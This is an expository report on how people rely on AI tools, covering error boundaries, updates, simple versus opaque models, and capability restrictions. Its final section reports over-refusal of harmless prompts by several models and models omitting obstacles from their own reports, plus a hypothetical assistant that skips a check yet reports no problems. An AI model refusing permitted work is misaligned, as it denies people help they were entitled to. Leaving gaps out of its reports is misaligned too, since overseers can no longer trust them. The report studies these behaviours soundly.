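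A system that is easy to understand can still have a complicated error boundary. Anyone can follow a clinic's five-question score, but it may fail whenever one of the hundreds of things it doesn't ask about matters. A neural network is impossible to follow, yet it might fail almost only on patients with one rare heart rhythm. If so, doctors would find the network's mistakes easier to anticipate. They can learn how the score works by reading it, but someone has to test each tool to find out where it fails.

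Designers can also tell users what they learn from testing. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes describing how an AI performs on particular groups of cases, so users don't have to learn this through their own mistakes. This is feasible for a chest-pain network, but a general assistant would need a separate description for every kind of task, and its users would have to remember which one applies.

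### When an update moves the errors

Once people have learned an error boundary, a better version of the system can make them perform worse. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 100 patients are over 80. The network is wrong about 12 of those 20 and right about everyone else, so its accuracy is 88%. The doctors have noticed that it often errs on patients over 80, so they judge those patients themselves and get 16 of the 20 right. They accept the network's answers for the other 80 patients, which are all right, so the clinic makes 96 correct decisions.

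The supplier then offers two updates that each raise the network's accuracy to 92%. With update A, the network makes only 2 mistakes among the over-80s but 6 new ones scattered among younger patients. With update B, it makes 8 mistakes among the over-80s and none among younger patients.

| Version | Network alone | Doctors still judge the over-80s themselves | Doctors always follow the network |
|---|---|---|---|
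| Old | 88 | 96 | 88 |
| Update A | 92 | 90 | 92 |
| Update B | 92 | 96 | 92 |

Under Update A, the doctors' old habit leads to six fewer correct decisions at the clinic. If they notice the change and start following the network for everyone, they get 92 right, which is still worse than before the update. The new errors are scattered, so the doctors can't tell which younger patients to check. Update B is no more accurate than A, but all its errors are in the group the doctors already check.

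Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call this property *compatibility* with users' earlier experience. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. They propose penalising a new version during training for mistakes the old one didn't make. This can reduce accuracy, and designers can choose how much to give up. The method needs a fixed set of cases for comparing the two versions. Nobody can list all the tasks for which people have learned to rely on a general assistant, so some users will probably find that an update has broken something that used to work.

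### Learning when to ask for help

People need to know how good they are at a task themselves, as well as where a system fails. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could combine the two. Participants watched moving dots on a screen and judged whether some of them were drifting left or right. They were right about 95% of the time when many dots moved together, but barely better than chance when few did. An algorithm was right 70% of the time on both versions, and the researchers told participants this.

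In one experiment, 162 students could get an algorithm's recommendation by pressing a key and waiting a second. All of them had practised the easy version of the task, and half had also practised the hard version and seen how badly they did.

| | Asked for help on easy trials | Asked for help on hard trials |
|---|---|---|
| Practised easy trials only | 8% | 30% |
| Practised both | 8% | 40% |

People used the algorithm mainly on trials where it was better than they were. Practice on hard trials made them use it more on hard trials, but not on easy ones. They still asked for its recommendation too rarely, and got 61% of the hard trials right when they would have averaged 70% by always asking for it and following it.

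Liang and colleagues also gave some participants a summary of their own accuracy after each block of trials. The summaries had no overall effect on how often participants asked for help, but they lowered requests from 24% to 15% among those who had never practised the hard version. The researchers tentatively suggest that these people used the summaries to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

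Feedback had a similar effect in a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues that the paper describes. Participants predicted which students had made the honours roll, with the help of a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Most departed from the rule and did worse than if they had followed it. They departed from it more when they got feedback.

Liang's participants could see at once whether a trial was hard, which made the boundary unusually easy to learn. But a doctor who asks a general assistant about an unfamiliar drug may not be able to tell whether her question is hard.

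### Declining to answer and admitting uncertainty

A system can also show its limits question by question, by declining those it would probably get wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and its user accepts every answer. The supplier then makes it decline 15 questions, 10 of which it would have got wrong. The user answers those 15 herself and gets 60% of them right. She now has 84 right answers, 75 from the assistant and 9 of her own. If the assistant had declined 15 questions at random, she would have had 77, with 68 from the assistant and 9 of her own. Declining helps her only if the system can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

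Making language models larger and training them to follow instructions has tended to make them decline fewer questions. Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared several families of models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature. The later models were more accurate, but they often gave a plausible wrong answer where an earlier model would have avoided the question. They still weren't fully reliable on easy questions, so there was no level of difficulty at which users could safely stop checking the answers.

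Newer models can predict their own failures to some extent, but not reliably. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate, before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks, how likely they were to solve it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. On these tasks, the researchers had every model answer without reasoning at length first, because a model that reasons might solve the task while estimating its chances.

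Such predictions were barely better than chance, even for GPT-5, in research on exam questions reported in The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*. The finding in the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests a possible reason. If a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how firmly it has settled on an answer, the model will also report high confidence in wrong answers it has firmly settled on.

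A system can give an answer and say that it is unsure instead of declining, which leaves the choice to the user. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) tested this with medical questions. When a fictional AI search engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. Outside an experiment, this helps only if the system expresses doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong, because users learn to ignore hedging that appears on every answer.

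If an assistant refuses a request for safety reasons, the user may also conclude that it couldn't have answered, even though the refusal doesn't show whether it could.

### Features, labels and promises

People form expectations about a system's scope before they use it, and those expectations influence which system they pick. In *Feature Fatigue* (2005), Thompson, Hamilton and Rust had people evaluate and choose between electronic products with different numbers of features. People cared more about what a product could do before they used it, and more about how easy it was to use afterwards. They therefore tended to choose products with more features than they turned out to want. The paper suggests that companies might do better in the long run with simpler, more specialised products.

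This may apply less directly to a general language model, because extra abilities don't add buttons or menus. A person who only wants letters drafted can ignore its other abilities. But users have to work out which of the many tasks the assistant attempts are ones it can do well, and a new buyer may not realize this for months.

Labels also affect trust. In an online shopping experiment, Koh and Sundar (2010) found that people tended to trust technology presented as specialised more than technology presented as general. But a label can narrow people's expectations without changing what the system does. If a company names a general language model "Contract Assistant", lawyers may expect more expertise than it has, and the model will still attempt every other task. The name helps lawyers judge how far to trust the model only if the company has tested it on contracts or restricted it to the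 contracts it handles well.

Khadpe and colleagues (2020) described the same conversational agent to different people through metaphors that implied more or less competence. Hidden human operators played the agent and didn't know which description each person had read. People rated the agent more highly after using it if the description had led them to expect little, but they preferred to try agents that sounded competent. A supplier that promises little may therefore have fewer but more satisfied users. More satisfied users don't necessarily rely on the agent more appropriately, since someone who is pleasantly surprised may go on to trust it too much.

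Presenting a system as humanlike changes people's expectations about more than its competence. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that messages describing language models as companions changed which mental abilities people thought the models had. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment gives a practical reason to be careful with such messages, since more people chose the best division of work when the AI looked less like a person.

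### Purpose-built and general assistants

The most direct test of narrow scope would give some people a purpose-built assistant and others a general one, then compare their decisions. Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) come close in *Lighthouse*, with an assistant for exploring civil rights archives at the University of South Carolina, but they compared only the systems' answers, not what people did with them.

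Aydin and colleagues built several versions of a question-answering system. A rule-based version matches each question to a stored answer and gives its sources, but can't answer anything its makers didn't anticipate. Others use a small language model, with or without extra training on the archive, and will attempt any question. A hybrid uses the language model first, then switches to the stored answers if the subject is sensitive or the model's answer seems uncertain. They describe the choice between versions as a trade-off between trust and coverage.

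On 50 factual questions, the rule-based version did best, followed by the hybrid and then the language model trained on the archive. But the researchers had built the rule-based version with questions from the same set, so it already held the answers. The scoring also measured how closely the wording matched a reference answer, which penalised the general model for writing several sentences where the reference had a few words. On ten questions that called for judgement, the rule-based version and the hybrid again did well, and the general model did better than the one trained on the archive. Aydin and colleagues think this was largely because its longer answers were closer in style to the references.

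To produce the stored answer to a question that called for judgement, three history graduate students each wrote a version, a scholar combined the three, and another expert assessed the result. A visitor who asks one of those questions gets an answer that historians have checked.

The archive can't tell from the results which version would serve its visitors best, because visitors will ask their own questions. Suppose they ask 100 questions and the stored answers cover 40. The rule-based version answers those 40 correctly and declines the rest, while a general assistant answers all 100 and gets 80 right. A historian who checks every answer against the documents would probably prefer the general assistant, because she would catch most of its 20 mistakes and get twice as many useful answers. A school pupil who copies the answers into an essay would copy no mistakes from the rule-based version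 and 20 from the general assistant.

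## What accuracy a simpler model gives up, and when that is repaid

The clinic example assumes that the five-question score is right for eight fewer patients in 100 than the neural network, but researchers disagree about whether simple models lose that much accuracy. Doctors can make up for a gap of one percentage point by using the score a little better than they would use the network, but they may not be able to make up for a gap of eight or ten points.

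### Tables of meaningful facts

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, blood pressure and earlier illnesses. She argues that once such data has been carefully prepared, much simpler models often do about as well as neural networks.

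Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It takes in more than 130 factors. In data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm found three rules that together had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

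However, COMPAS does not represent modern machine learning well. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a model with 130 factors does not necessarily predict better than one with three, but it does not show how well a neural network would have predicted. Rudin cites other research in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

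When Rudin's team worked on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed set of data differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret the results, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark that tests every method on the same fixed data can't measure this benefit.

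She also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. A limited amount of data can't single out one best model, so many different models will be nearly as accurate as the best. She calls this collection the *Rashomon set*. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin presents this as a conjecture, and such a model can be hard to find even if it exists. One way to search is to look for the model that minimises

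$$\text{share of training cases it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

where $\lambda$ is the accuracy one is willing to give up to make the model one rule shorter. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place.

Rudin uses "interpretable" more broadly than this report uses "simple". In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box and explain it. One prize went to an interpretable model that performed as well as a black box. It was an additive model, which scores each factor separately and adds up the results. A user can inspect each part of such a model, but may not be able to work through all of it for a given loan.

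### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys still disagree about this trade-off. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes more interpretable models as generally less accurate, particularly on complex tasks. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that opaque models were more accurate on 16 tasks from drug research, but that interpretable models gave up only a limited amount of accuracy.

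The loss varies a great deal between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three opaque methods with two interpretable ones, logistic regression (which adds up weighted factors) and decision trees, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal importance. On five of seven datasets, the best opaque method beat the better interpretable one by less than 0.05. On the other two, the gaps were 0.10 and 0.19.

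On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36, but a decision tree scored 0.93. A researcher who tried only logistic regression would have greatly overstated how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up. But the comparison may understate how much accuracy is lost with a model simple enough for users to follow, because a decision tree can grow hundreds of branches, and few users could follow one that large.

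It is hard to know in advance which interpretable method to try. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 of them on 216 real datasets. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines (a modern additive model) and a method that searches for a formula usually did best. For choosing between two categories, as in the clinic's referrals, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't help predict which would be. Methods that searched for the smallest models took much longer to train.

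Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with each other, so their results don't show how much less accurate these methods were than opaque ones. They cite Kruschel and colleagues, who found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for additive models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) likewise calls explainable boosting machines competitive with opaque methods, but it relies on a benchmark from the documentation of the software that provides them.

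Opaque methods have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, found that newer neural networks matched or outperformed boosted decision trees, long a standard choice for tabular data. Combining several models improved results further. An interpretable model that matched boosted trees in 2018 may therefore no longer match the best opaque system.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose that means 90% of the improvement over guessing. If guessing is right for 50 of every 100 patients and a complex model is right for 90, the simple model would be right for 86, four fewer than the complex one.

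### Predicting what people will do

Some simple rules use so little information that people can apply them in their heads. *Decoding human behavior with big data* (Katsikopoulos and Canellas, 2022) reviews how well such rules predict human behaviour. In one comparison over 64 tasks from various fields, two families of simple rules had an average error of 20.9%, compared with 20.4% for a standard decision-tree method. The simple rules did relatively better on the harder tasks. But the decision-tree method is also meant to be transparent, so the comparison provides little evidence of how simple rules compare with neural networks.

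In their bail example, a researcher observed several hundred hearings in two London courts and tried to predict the magistrates' decisions. Rules with only three features were right 89% of the time, compared with 79% for models that weighed 25 features. The three features were what the prosecution, the police and earlier courts had done about bail. The rules predicted what magistrates would decide, not whether a defendant would turn up for trial, so their accuracy doesn't show that the decisions were good.

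Google Flu Trends is a better test because it predicted something that mattered. It was an opaque system for estimating how many people were seeing a doctor about flu. A model that used only the latest official figure was more accurate.

Katsikopoulos and Canellas explain such results by how stable the situation is. A complex model learns many detailed patterns, which help only if they continue. In social life, many don't, and a rule that ignored them loses nothing when they disappear. On this view, people have to give up transparency to gain accuracy only where the world is stable or changes predictably. The clinic would then be a mixed case, since heart attacks look much the same from year to year but the hospital's equipment and records may change.

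### Images and language

Katsikopoulos and Canellas exempt images, video and speech from their argument, and Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in recognising images. A single pixel, unlike a blood pressure reading, means nothing on its own, so a short rule about individual pixels would be useless. The system first has to learn which combinations of pixels matter.

Rudin proposes building interpretability into the network. In one design, the network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of its training photographs. These comparisons determine its answer, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. But a user still can't follow how the network measures similarity, so the model isn't simple.

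Simple models fall further short on language tasks. None of these comparisons includes a simple model that can summarise a patient's record or draft a letter. A clinic that insisted on a simple model for those tasks would have to do without an AI tool or accept something like a set of stored answers.

### A break-even case

How much better would people have to use a simpler model to make up for its lower accuracy? The following numbers are an invented illustration. A person is right 70% of the time, and her errors are independent of the model's. An opaque model is right 90% of the time. With it, her RAIR (how often she switches when only the model is right) is 0.75, and her RSR (how often she keeps her answer when only she is right) is 0.30. By the accuracy formula introduced with those measures, she ends up right in

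$$0.63 + 0.75 \times 0.27 + 0.30 \times 0.07 = 85.35\%$$

of cases. Now give her a simple model that is right 80% of the time. If her RAIR stays the same, she matches that result when

$$0.56 + 0.75 \times 0.24 + \text{RSR} \times 0.14 = 0.8535$$

which requires an RSR of about 0.81. Understanding the model would have to lead her to keep about eight in ten of her threatened right answers instead of three in ten, without making her any less willing to accept good advice. If she discounts the simple model and her RAIR falls to 0.60, no RSR is high enough. Even if she never gave up a right answer, she would be right only 84.4% of the time.

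The requirement depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Accuracy of the simple model | RSR needed if RAIR stays at 0.75 | RSR needed if RAIR falls to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no gap) | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 89% | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 85% | 0.64 | impossible |
| 80% | 0.81 | impossible |

If Rudin is right that the accuracy gap is often about a percentage point, a modest improvement in catching errors makes up for it. But the last column shows that discounting the simpler model's advice can lower the accuracy of final decisions more than the gap does. People gave a forecast less weight when they learned it was just an average, so a simpler model could realistically lower RAIR.

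A rise in RSR from 0.30 to 0.81 would be hard to achieve. It might happen where a tool makes its mistakes obvious, as in the mazes where a broken route turned blue. RSR is also high when people ignore advice, as those without explanations often did in the bird experiment.

The answer would change if the person's errors were correlated with the model's. If they are independent, she is also wrong in 30% of the cases that a model gets wrong. Suppose that share is 50% for both models, because the same cases are hard for everyone. Her accuracy with the opaque model hardly changes (85.25%), but with the simple one and a RAIR of 0.75, she can't get above 85% even with a perfect RSR. If the share is only 10%, an RSR of 0.69 is enough to match the opaque model. The simple model's main advantage in this example is that she can correct it, and she can't correct errors that she also makes. A five-question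 score may well make many of the same errors as a doctor, since it is based on things she already considers.

### Whether trust has to rest on understanding

Some philosophers and computer scientists would object to making this comparison at all, because they think a person should simply trust the model that performs best. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is a tool that turns inputs into outputs. It has no intentions, so trusting it can only concern how it will behave.
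2. Trust has to be trust to do something in particular, such as identifying heart attacks among this clinic's patients.
3. The best evidence that a system will do that is a test on cases of the same kind.
4. Anyone who can run the system freely can test it without knowing how it works.
5. Understanding is therefore unnecessary for warranted trust, and a strong opaque model that passes the test deserves more trust than a weak transparent one.

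Shen adds that understanding often isn't enough either. A convincing theory of how a drug works doesn't replace a clinical trial, and a programmer who has read some code still has to run it. But he accepts that inspection alone can be enough for a simple model with a simple job.

Alex John London (2019) reaches a similar view from medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. London argues that a less accurate model puts patients at risk, so a general preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect benefits that offset the risk. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) summarise and dispute his argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

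The weakest point in Shen's argument is the fourth premise. Testing requires a clear definition of success and suitable cases, and the clinic may have few patients with a rare heart rhythm. Shen accepts both points, and says that looking inside a model can reveal a failure with little or no data. Understanding a model is more useful for finding its faults than for proving that it works well. For example, if we know that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, we can tell without testing it on a thousand photographs that it will fail on sauce without a spoon.

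Hatherley and colleagues attack a different assumption. They argue that:

1. The purpose of a medical AI system is to improve patients' health, and accuracy is only a means to that.
2. Its effect on patients depends on how doctors interpret its output and whether they act on it.
3. Doctors may reject or misuse an opaque system more than one they understand.
4. A less accurate system that doctors understand can therefore sometimes be better for patients.

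The break-even case supports their first two premises. The opaque model is right 90% of the time, but the person using it is right only 85.35% of the time, so testing the model alone would overstate the accuracy patients get. Katsikopoulos and Canellas also cite research on a real example, the risk scores that judges use in Virginia. The scores changed the length of sentences, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

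The case also shows how much depends on the third premise, that interpretability raises RSR a great deal and leaves RAIR unchanged. Experiments have often found the opposite. Hatherley and colleagues cite research linking opacity to people's reluctance to use algorithms, but the Tapestry allocators accepted more recommendations from the opaque model than from the simple one.

Their argument is stronger when applied to adoption. Suppose every doctor would use the simple model, with a RAIR of 0.60 and an RSR of 0.80. They would be right 81.6% of the time. Doctors who use the opaque model are right 85.35% of the time, but those who refuse it stay at 70%. On average, doctors would therefore be right more often with the simple model if fewer than about three-quarters of them would use the opaque one. The clinic could find out how many would by trying the opaque model.

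A defender of Shen or London could reply that the clinic should change how doctors use the opaque model. Always following it would give 90% accuracy, which the person with the simple model can't reach at a RAIR of 0.75, however high her RSR. That reply is good where the clinic can safely defer to the model, but it doesn't help where doctors must make the final decision and often overrule the model.

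The two sides disagree less than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. London allows for offsetting benefits, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could do a lot of good. They mostly disagree about who has to produce the evidence. A trial comparing patients' outcomes under the two tools would satisfy both sides.

### Contesting, checking and auditing

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether people can dispute decisions that harm them. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after a report that included a high COMPAS score. He couldn't examine how the tool had calculated the score because the method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal and said he would have received the same sentence without the score. Publishing the formula would have given him something to dispute, but even a three-rule model wouldn't have helped him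 if its owner had kept the rules secret.

A simpler model's inputs are easier to check. If clerks enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5% of forms with five. Most of those mistakes may not change the result. A defendant can check five entries in a minute, and a judge can see what a short formula leaves out. Rudin suspects many judges don't know that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime.

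Finding bias in a model requires both reading it, to see which facts it uses, and testing its outputs, to see how it treats different groups. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with its own formula, which included race, and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race except through its connection with age and criminal record. Access to the actual formula would have shown whether it used race, but not whether the tool was fair, since a formula that doesn't use race can still make more mistakes about one group than another.

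Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The clinic would then know whether the gap in accuracy was one point or eight. She also considers banning opaque models for some high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well.

### How simplifying can create inequity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplifying a rule reduces fairness as well as accuracy, although people often expect simple rules to be fairer because everyone can inspect them. They imagine an institution that ranks applicants and admits those at the top. Each applicant's features fully determine their quality, so group membership makes no difference once the features are known. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that its members less often have the features that go with high quality.

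A simple rule, in their definition, looks at some features and ignores the others. It puts everyone who matches on the chosen features into one class and gives them all the class average. Short decision trees work this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove two things about such rules:

- For any simple rule, there is a more complex one that is never worse, and sometimes better, both for the average quality of those admitted and for the share who come from the disadvantaged group.
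- If a simple rule ignores group membership, adding it makes the rule more accurate and reduces the disadvantaged group's share.

In an invented example, a college has 90 places and 200 applicants with identical grades, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group. Applicants with a strong essay are worth 90 points and the others 50. Sixty of the advantaged applicants and 30 of the disadvantaged applicants have strong essays. To simplify admissions, the college stops reading essays and chooses applicants by lottery.

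| How the college chooses | Average quality | Share from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| By lot, ignoring essays | 68 | 50% |
| Admits the advantaged group first | 74 | 0% |
| Admits disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then draws lots | 72.7 | 61% |
| Ranks everyone by essay | 90 | 33% |

The second row shows the incentive to use group membership. A college that reads essays has no reason to consider which group an applicant belongs to, but once it stops reading them, group membership helps predict what the essays would have shown. Racial gaps in interview invitations grew when American localities barred employers from asking about criminal records, and one interpretation is that employers similarly used race as a substitute for the missing information.

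The ranking in the third row improves on the lottery in both respects, as the theorem guarantees, but it does so by treating the groups differently, which the law may forbid. The theorem doesn't imply that the most accurate ranking is the most equal. In the last row, reading everyone's essay gives the college much better students than the lottery does, but fewer from the disadvantaged group.

The proof also depends on its definition of a simple rule. The clinic's five-question score doesn't quite fit that definition, because it gives the same total to patients with different answers. And the proof compares a simple rule with the true quality of each applicant, which no real model has access to. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that a simpler model sometimes predicts new cases better because a complex one has fitted chance patterns in its training data.

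## When an assistant lacks or withholds a capability that would have helped

The five-question score is less accurate than the clinic's network, but it gives the doctor an answer for every patient. A general assistant sometimes gives her no answer, or a weaker one than it could have given. How much this harms her depends on whether she notices and where else she can get help.

### How capabilities go missing

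A capability can be missing for several reasons, and users can't always tell which one applies.

| Why it is missing | Example | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never built it | The chest-pain network can't read X-rays | The network has nowhere to put an X-ray, but a general assistant may attempt a task it can't do |
| Training removed it | A developer deletes texts on a dangerous subject from the training data | Vague or wrong answers that look like ordinary ignorance |
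| A rule forbids it | An assistant won't write code for breaking into a computer | Usually a refusal |
| Only approved users get it | A bank's security team gets help that the public doesn't | A refusal, perhaps with directions for applying |
| A product setting turns it off | A hospital disables web search in its assistant | A missing button, or an answer from memory |

A capability can be unavailable for several reasons at once. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak in which its models refuse fewer requests from approved security teams. According to OpenAI's help page, approval has no effect until an administrator enables the access, and in the company's coding app the user also has to turn on a switch that is off by default. An approved engineer who doesn't know about the switch gets the same refusals as everyone else, and may conclude that the model can't do the work.

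When an assistant refuses to answer a doctor's question, or declines because it would probably be wrong, she knows that she still needs an answer and can call a pharmacist. If it gives her a weaker answer that looks complete, she has no reason to keep looking. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes a small study of people who asked for help with software. Most participants followed an assistant's steps without questioning them, and one went on trusting ChatGPT after it recommended a "Zigzag" menu option that didn't exist. With another assistant, 14 of 16 participants assumed that an answer was right because it was well formatted. These assistants were making mistakes, not withholding help, but people who miss an invented menu option will probably also miss something left out on purpose.

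Suppose ten small firms ask an assistant to check their code, and each firm's code has a type of flaw that the assistant isn't allowed to analyse. If the assistant says it won't check for this type of flaw, perhaps seven firms get that check done elsewhere. If it skips the check and reports no problems, perhaps only one does, and the other nine release faulty code.

An assistant's report on its own work may not reveal such a gap. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) covers two models that OpenAI released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI found that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September, to leave obstacles they had met out of their reports.

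### When a restriction pays

Suppose a restriction affects a certain set of requests. A share $q$ of them would each have led to harm $h$ that the restriction prevents. Each of the others would have brought a benefit $b$, and the people who made them recover a share $r$ of it elsewhere, perhaps from another tool or a colleague. The restriction pays when

$$q \times h > (1 - q) \times b \times (1 - r)$$

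The left side is the harm prevented per affected request, and the right side is the benefit permanently lost. If 1% of the requests are harmful and each would do 50 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good, the restriction prevents $0.5b$ of harm and loses $0.99b \times (1 - r)$ of benefit. It is worthwhile only if people recover more than about half of the benefit ($r > 0.5$). The table shows how much they would have to recover under other assumptions.

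| Harmful share of the affected requests | If harm is 50 times the benefit | If harm is 1,000 times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | none |
| 1 in 100 | 49.5% | none |

The value of $h$ is easy to overestimate because attackers can also use other tools. Let $H$ be the full harm an attacker would do with the capability, and $s$ the share of it that the attacker can still do without it, so that $h = (1 - s) \times H$. If attackers find substitutes as easily as everyone else, $s$ equals $r$, and the factor $(1 - r)$ cancels out. The restriction then does more good than harm only when $q \times H$ exceeds $(1 - q) \times b$. If $q$ is 1% and $H$ is $50b$, this condition is not met, however many alternatives there are. Alternatives strengthen the case for a restriction only if legitimate users can reach them more easily than attackers can. A programme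 for approved users is meant to create that difference.

Developers can rarely measure $r$ because they don't see what people do after a refusal. A company may see from its logs that a user left, but not whether she found help from a competitor or gave up. An average would also hide large differences between users, since a bank with its own security department may recover nearly all of the benefit while a volunteer who maintains free software recovers none. Timing matters too, since help that arrives a week after an attack may be worthless. If an incomplete answer misleads people, $r$ can be negative. For example, a firm that receives a false all-clear and cancels its usual security review is worse off than if it had never asked.

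The harmful share $q$ is hard to measure because an attacker and a defender may type the same sentence, and any harm may happen months later, somewhere the developer can't see. Attackers may also respond to a restriction by disguising or abandoning their requests, so the requests a model refuses today don't show what people would ask for if the restriction ended.

The developer decides what to restrict, but other people bear most of the loss. A developer can expect blame if someone uses its model to shut down a hospital's computers. But if an attacker gets in through a flaw that the hospital's engineers would have found with the model's help, probably nobody will connect the attack with a refusal. This gives developers a reason to restrict too much. Competition gives them a reason to restrict less, because customers who get too many refusals can pay another company.

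### Refusals of harmless requests

Even a restriction with a good purpose can block requests it was never meant to cover, which researchers call over-refusal. XSTest, an early test for it by Röttger and colleagues, pairs safe requests with similar-looking unsafe ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) uses similar prompts, such as "How do I destroy my inbox before Monday morning?", which a model will refuse if it reacts to the word "destroy". The paper also describes a model that follows several instructions in a language lesson and then refuses a harmless one.

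*OR-Bench* (2024) expanded this kind of testing to 80,000 prompts that sound risky but aren't, with a set of 1,000 especially difficult ones. It also includes 600 toxic prompts, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by answering everything.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used OR-Bench and three other sets of prompts to test 21 models that anyone can download. They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. Here are five of the models on OR-Bench:

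| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with the rate of giving unsafe answers to toxic ones. Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Qwen did better than Llama on both measures. A developer whose model refuses many harmless requests therefore can't assume that safety requires those refusals, because training the model differently might reduce both kinds of error.

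Over-refusal also affects some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When someone wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, a related model replied that it couldn't give a response that might seem discriminatory. A rule meant to protect a group can make an assistant less useful to people in that group.

These models are older or smaller than the leading assistants of late 2026, and researchers wrote many of the prompts to provoke mistakes. The percentages don't show how often people get refusals in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a more recent model, handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needless caveats. OpenAI designed and ran those tests itself.

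### Answering in part

In 2025, OpenAI began to shift from training its models to refuse risky requests to training them to give "safe completions", which help as much as safety policy allows. The Astra system card accordingly scores whether a response breaks the policy, not whether the model refused. OR-Bench had already called refusal "a false binary". For example, an assistant asked to break into a login page to prove the page is insecure could explain the weakness and write a fix, but leave out the attack.

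People seem to prefer partial answers to direct refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that direct refusals consistently drew the most negative reactions, while reactions to partial answers were closest to those for full answers. But people may like partial answers better partly because the gap is less obvious, which would also make them more likely to rely on an answer that lacks something they need. If the assistant says what it left out, a partial answer should keep most of its usefulness without hiding the gap.

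The study also found that a model's response influences what people think it ought to do. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. If people who get a refusal tend to conclude that refusing was right, their approval isn't independent evidence that the developer's policy is good.

Refusals may also affect what people think of a system in general. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) rated their agreement with statements about refusals on a five-point scale, and their average answers were near the middle. They agreed slightly more that refusals were frustrating (3.35) and made them question an AI's reliability (3.25) than that refusals were a sign of failure (2.99). The answers varied a lot, with some participants minding refusals a great deal and others hardly at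 all.

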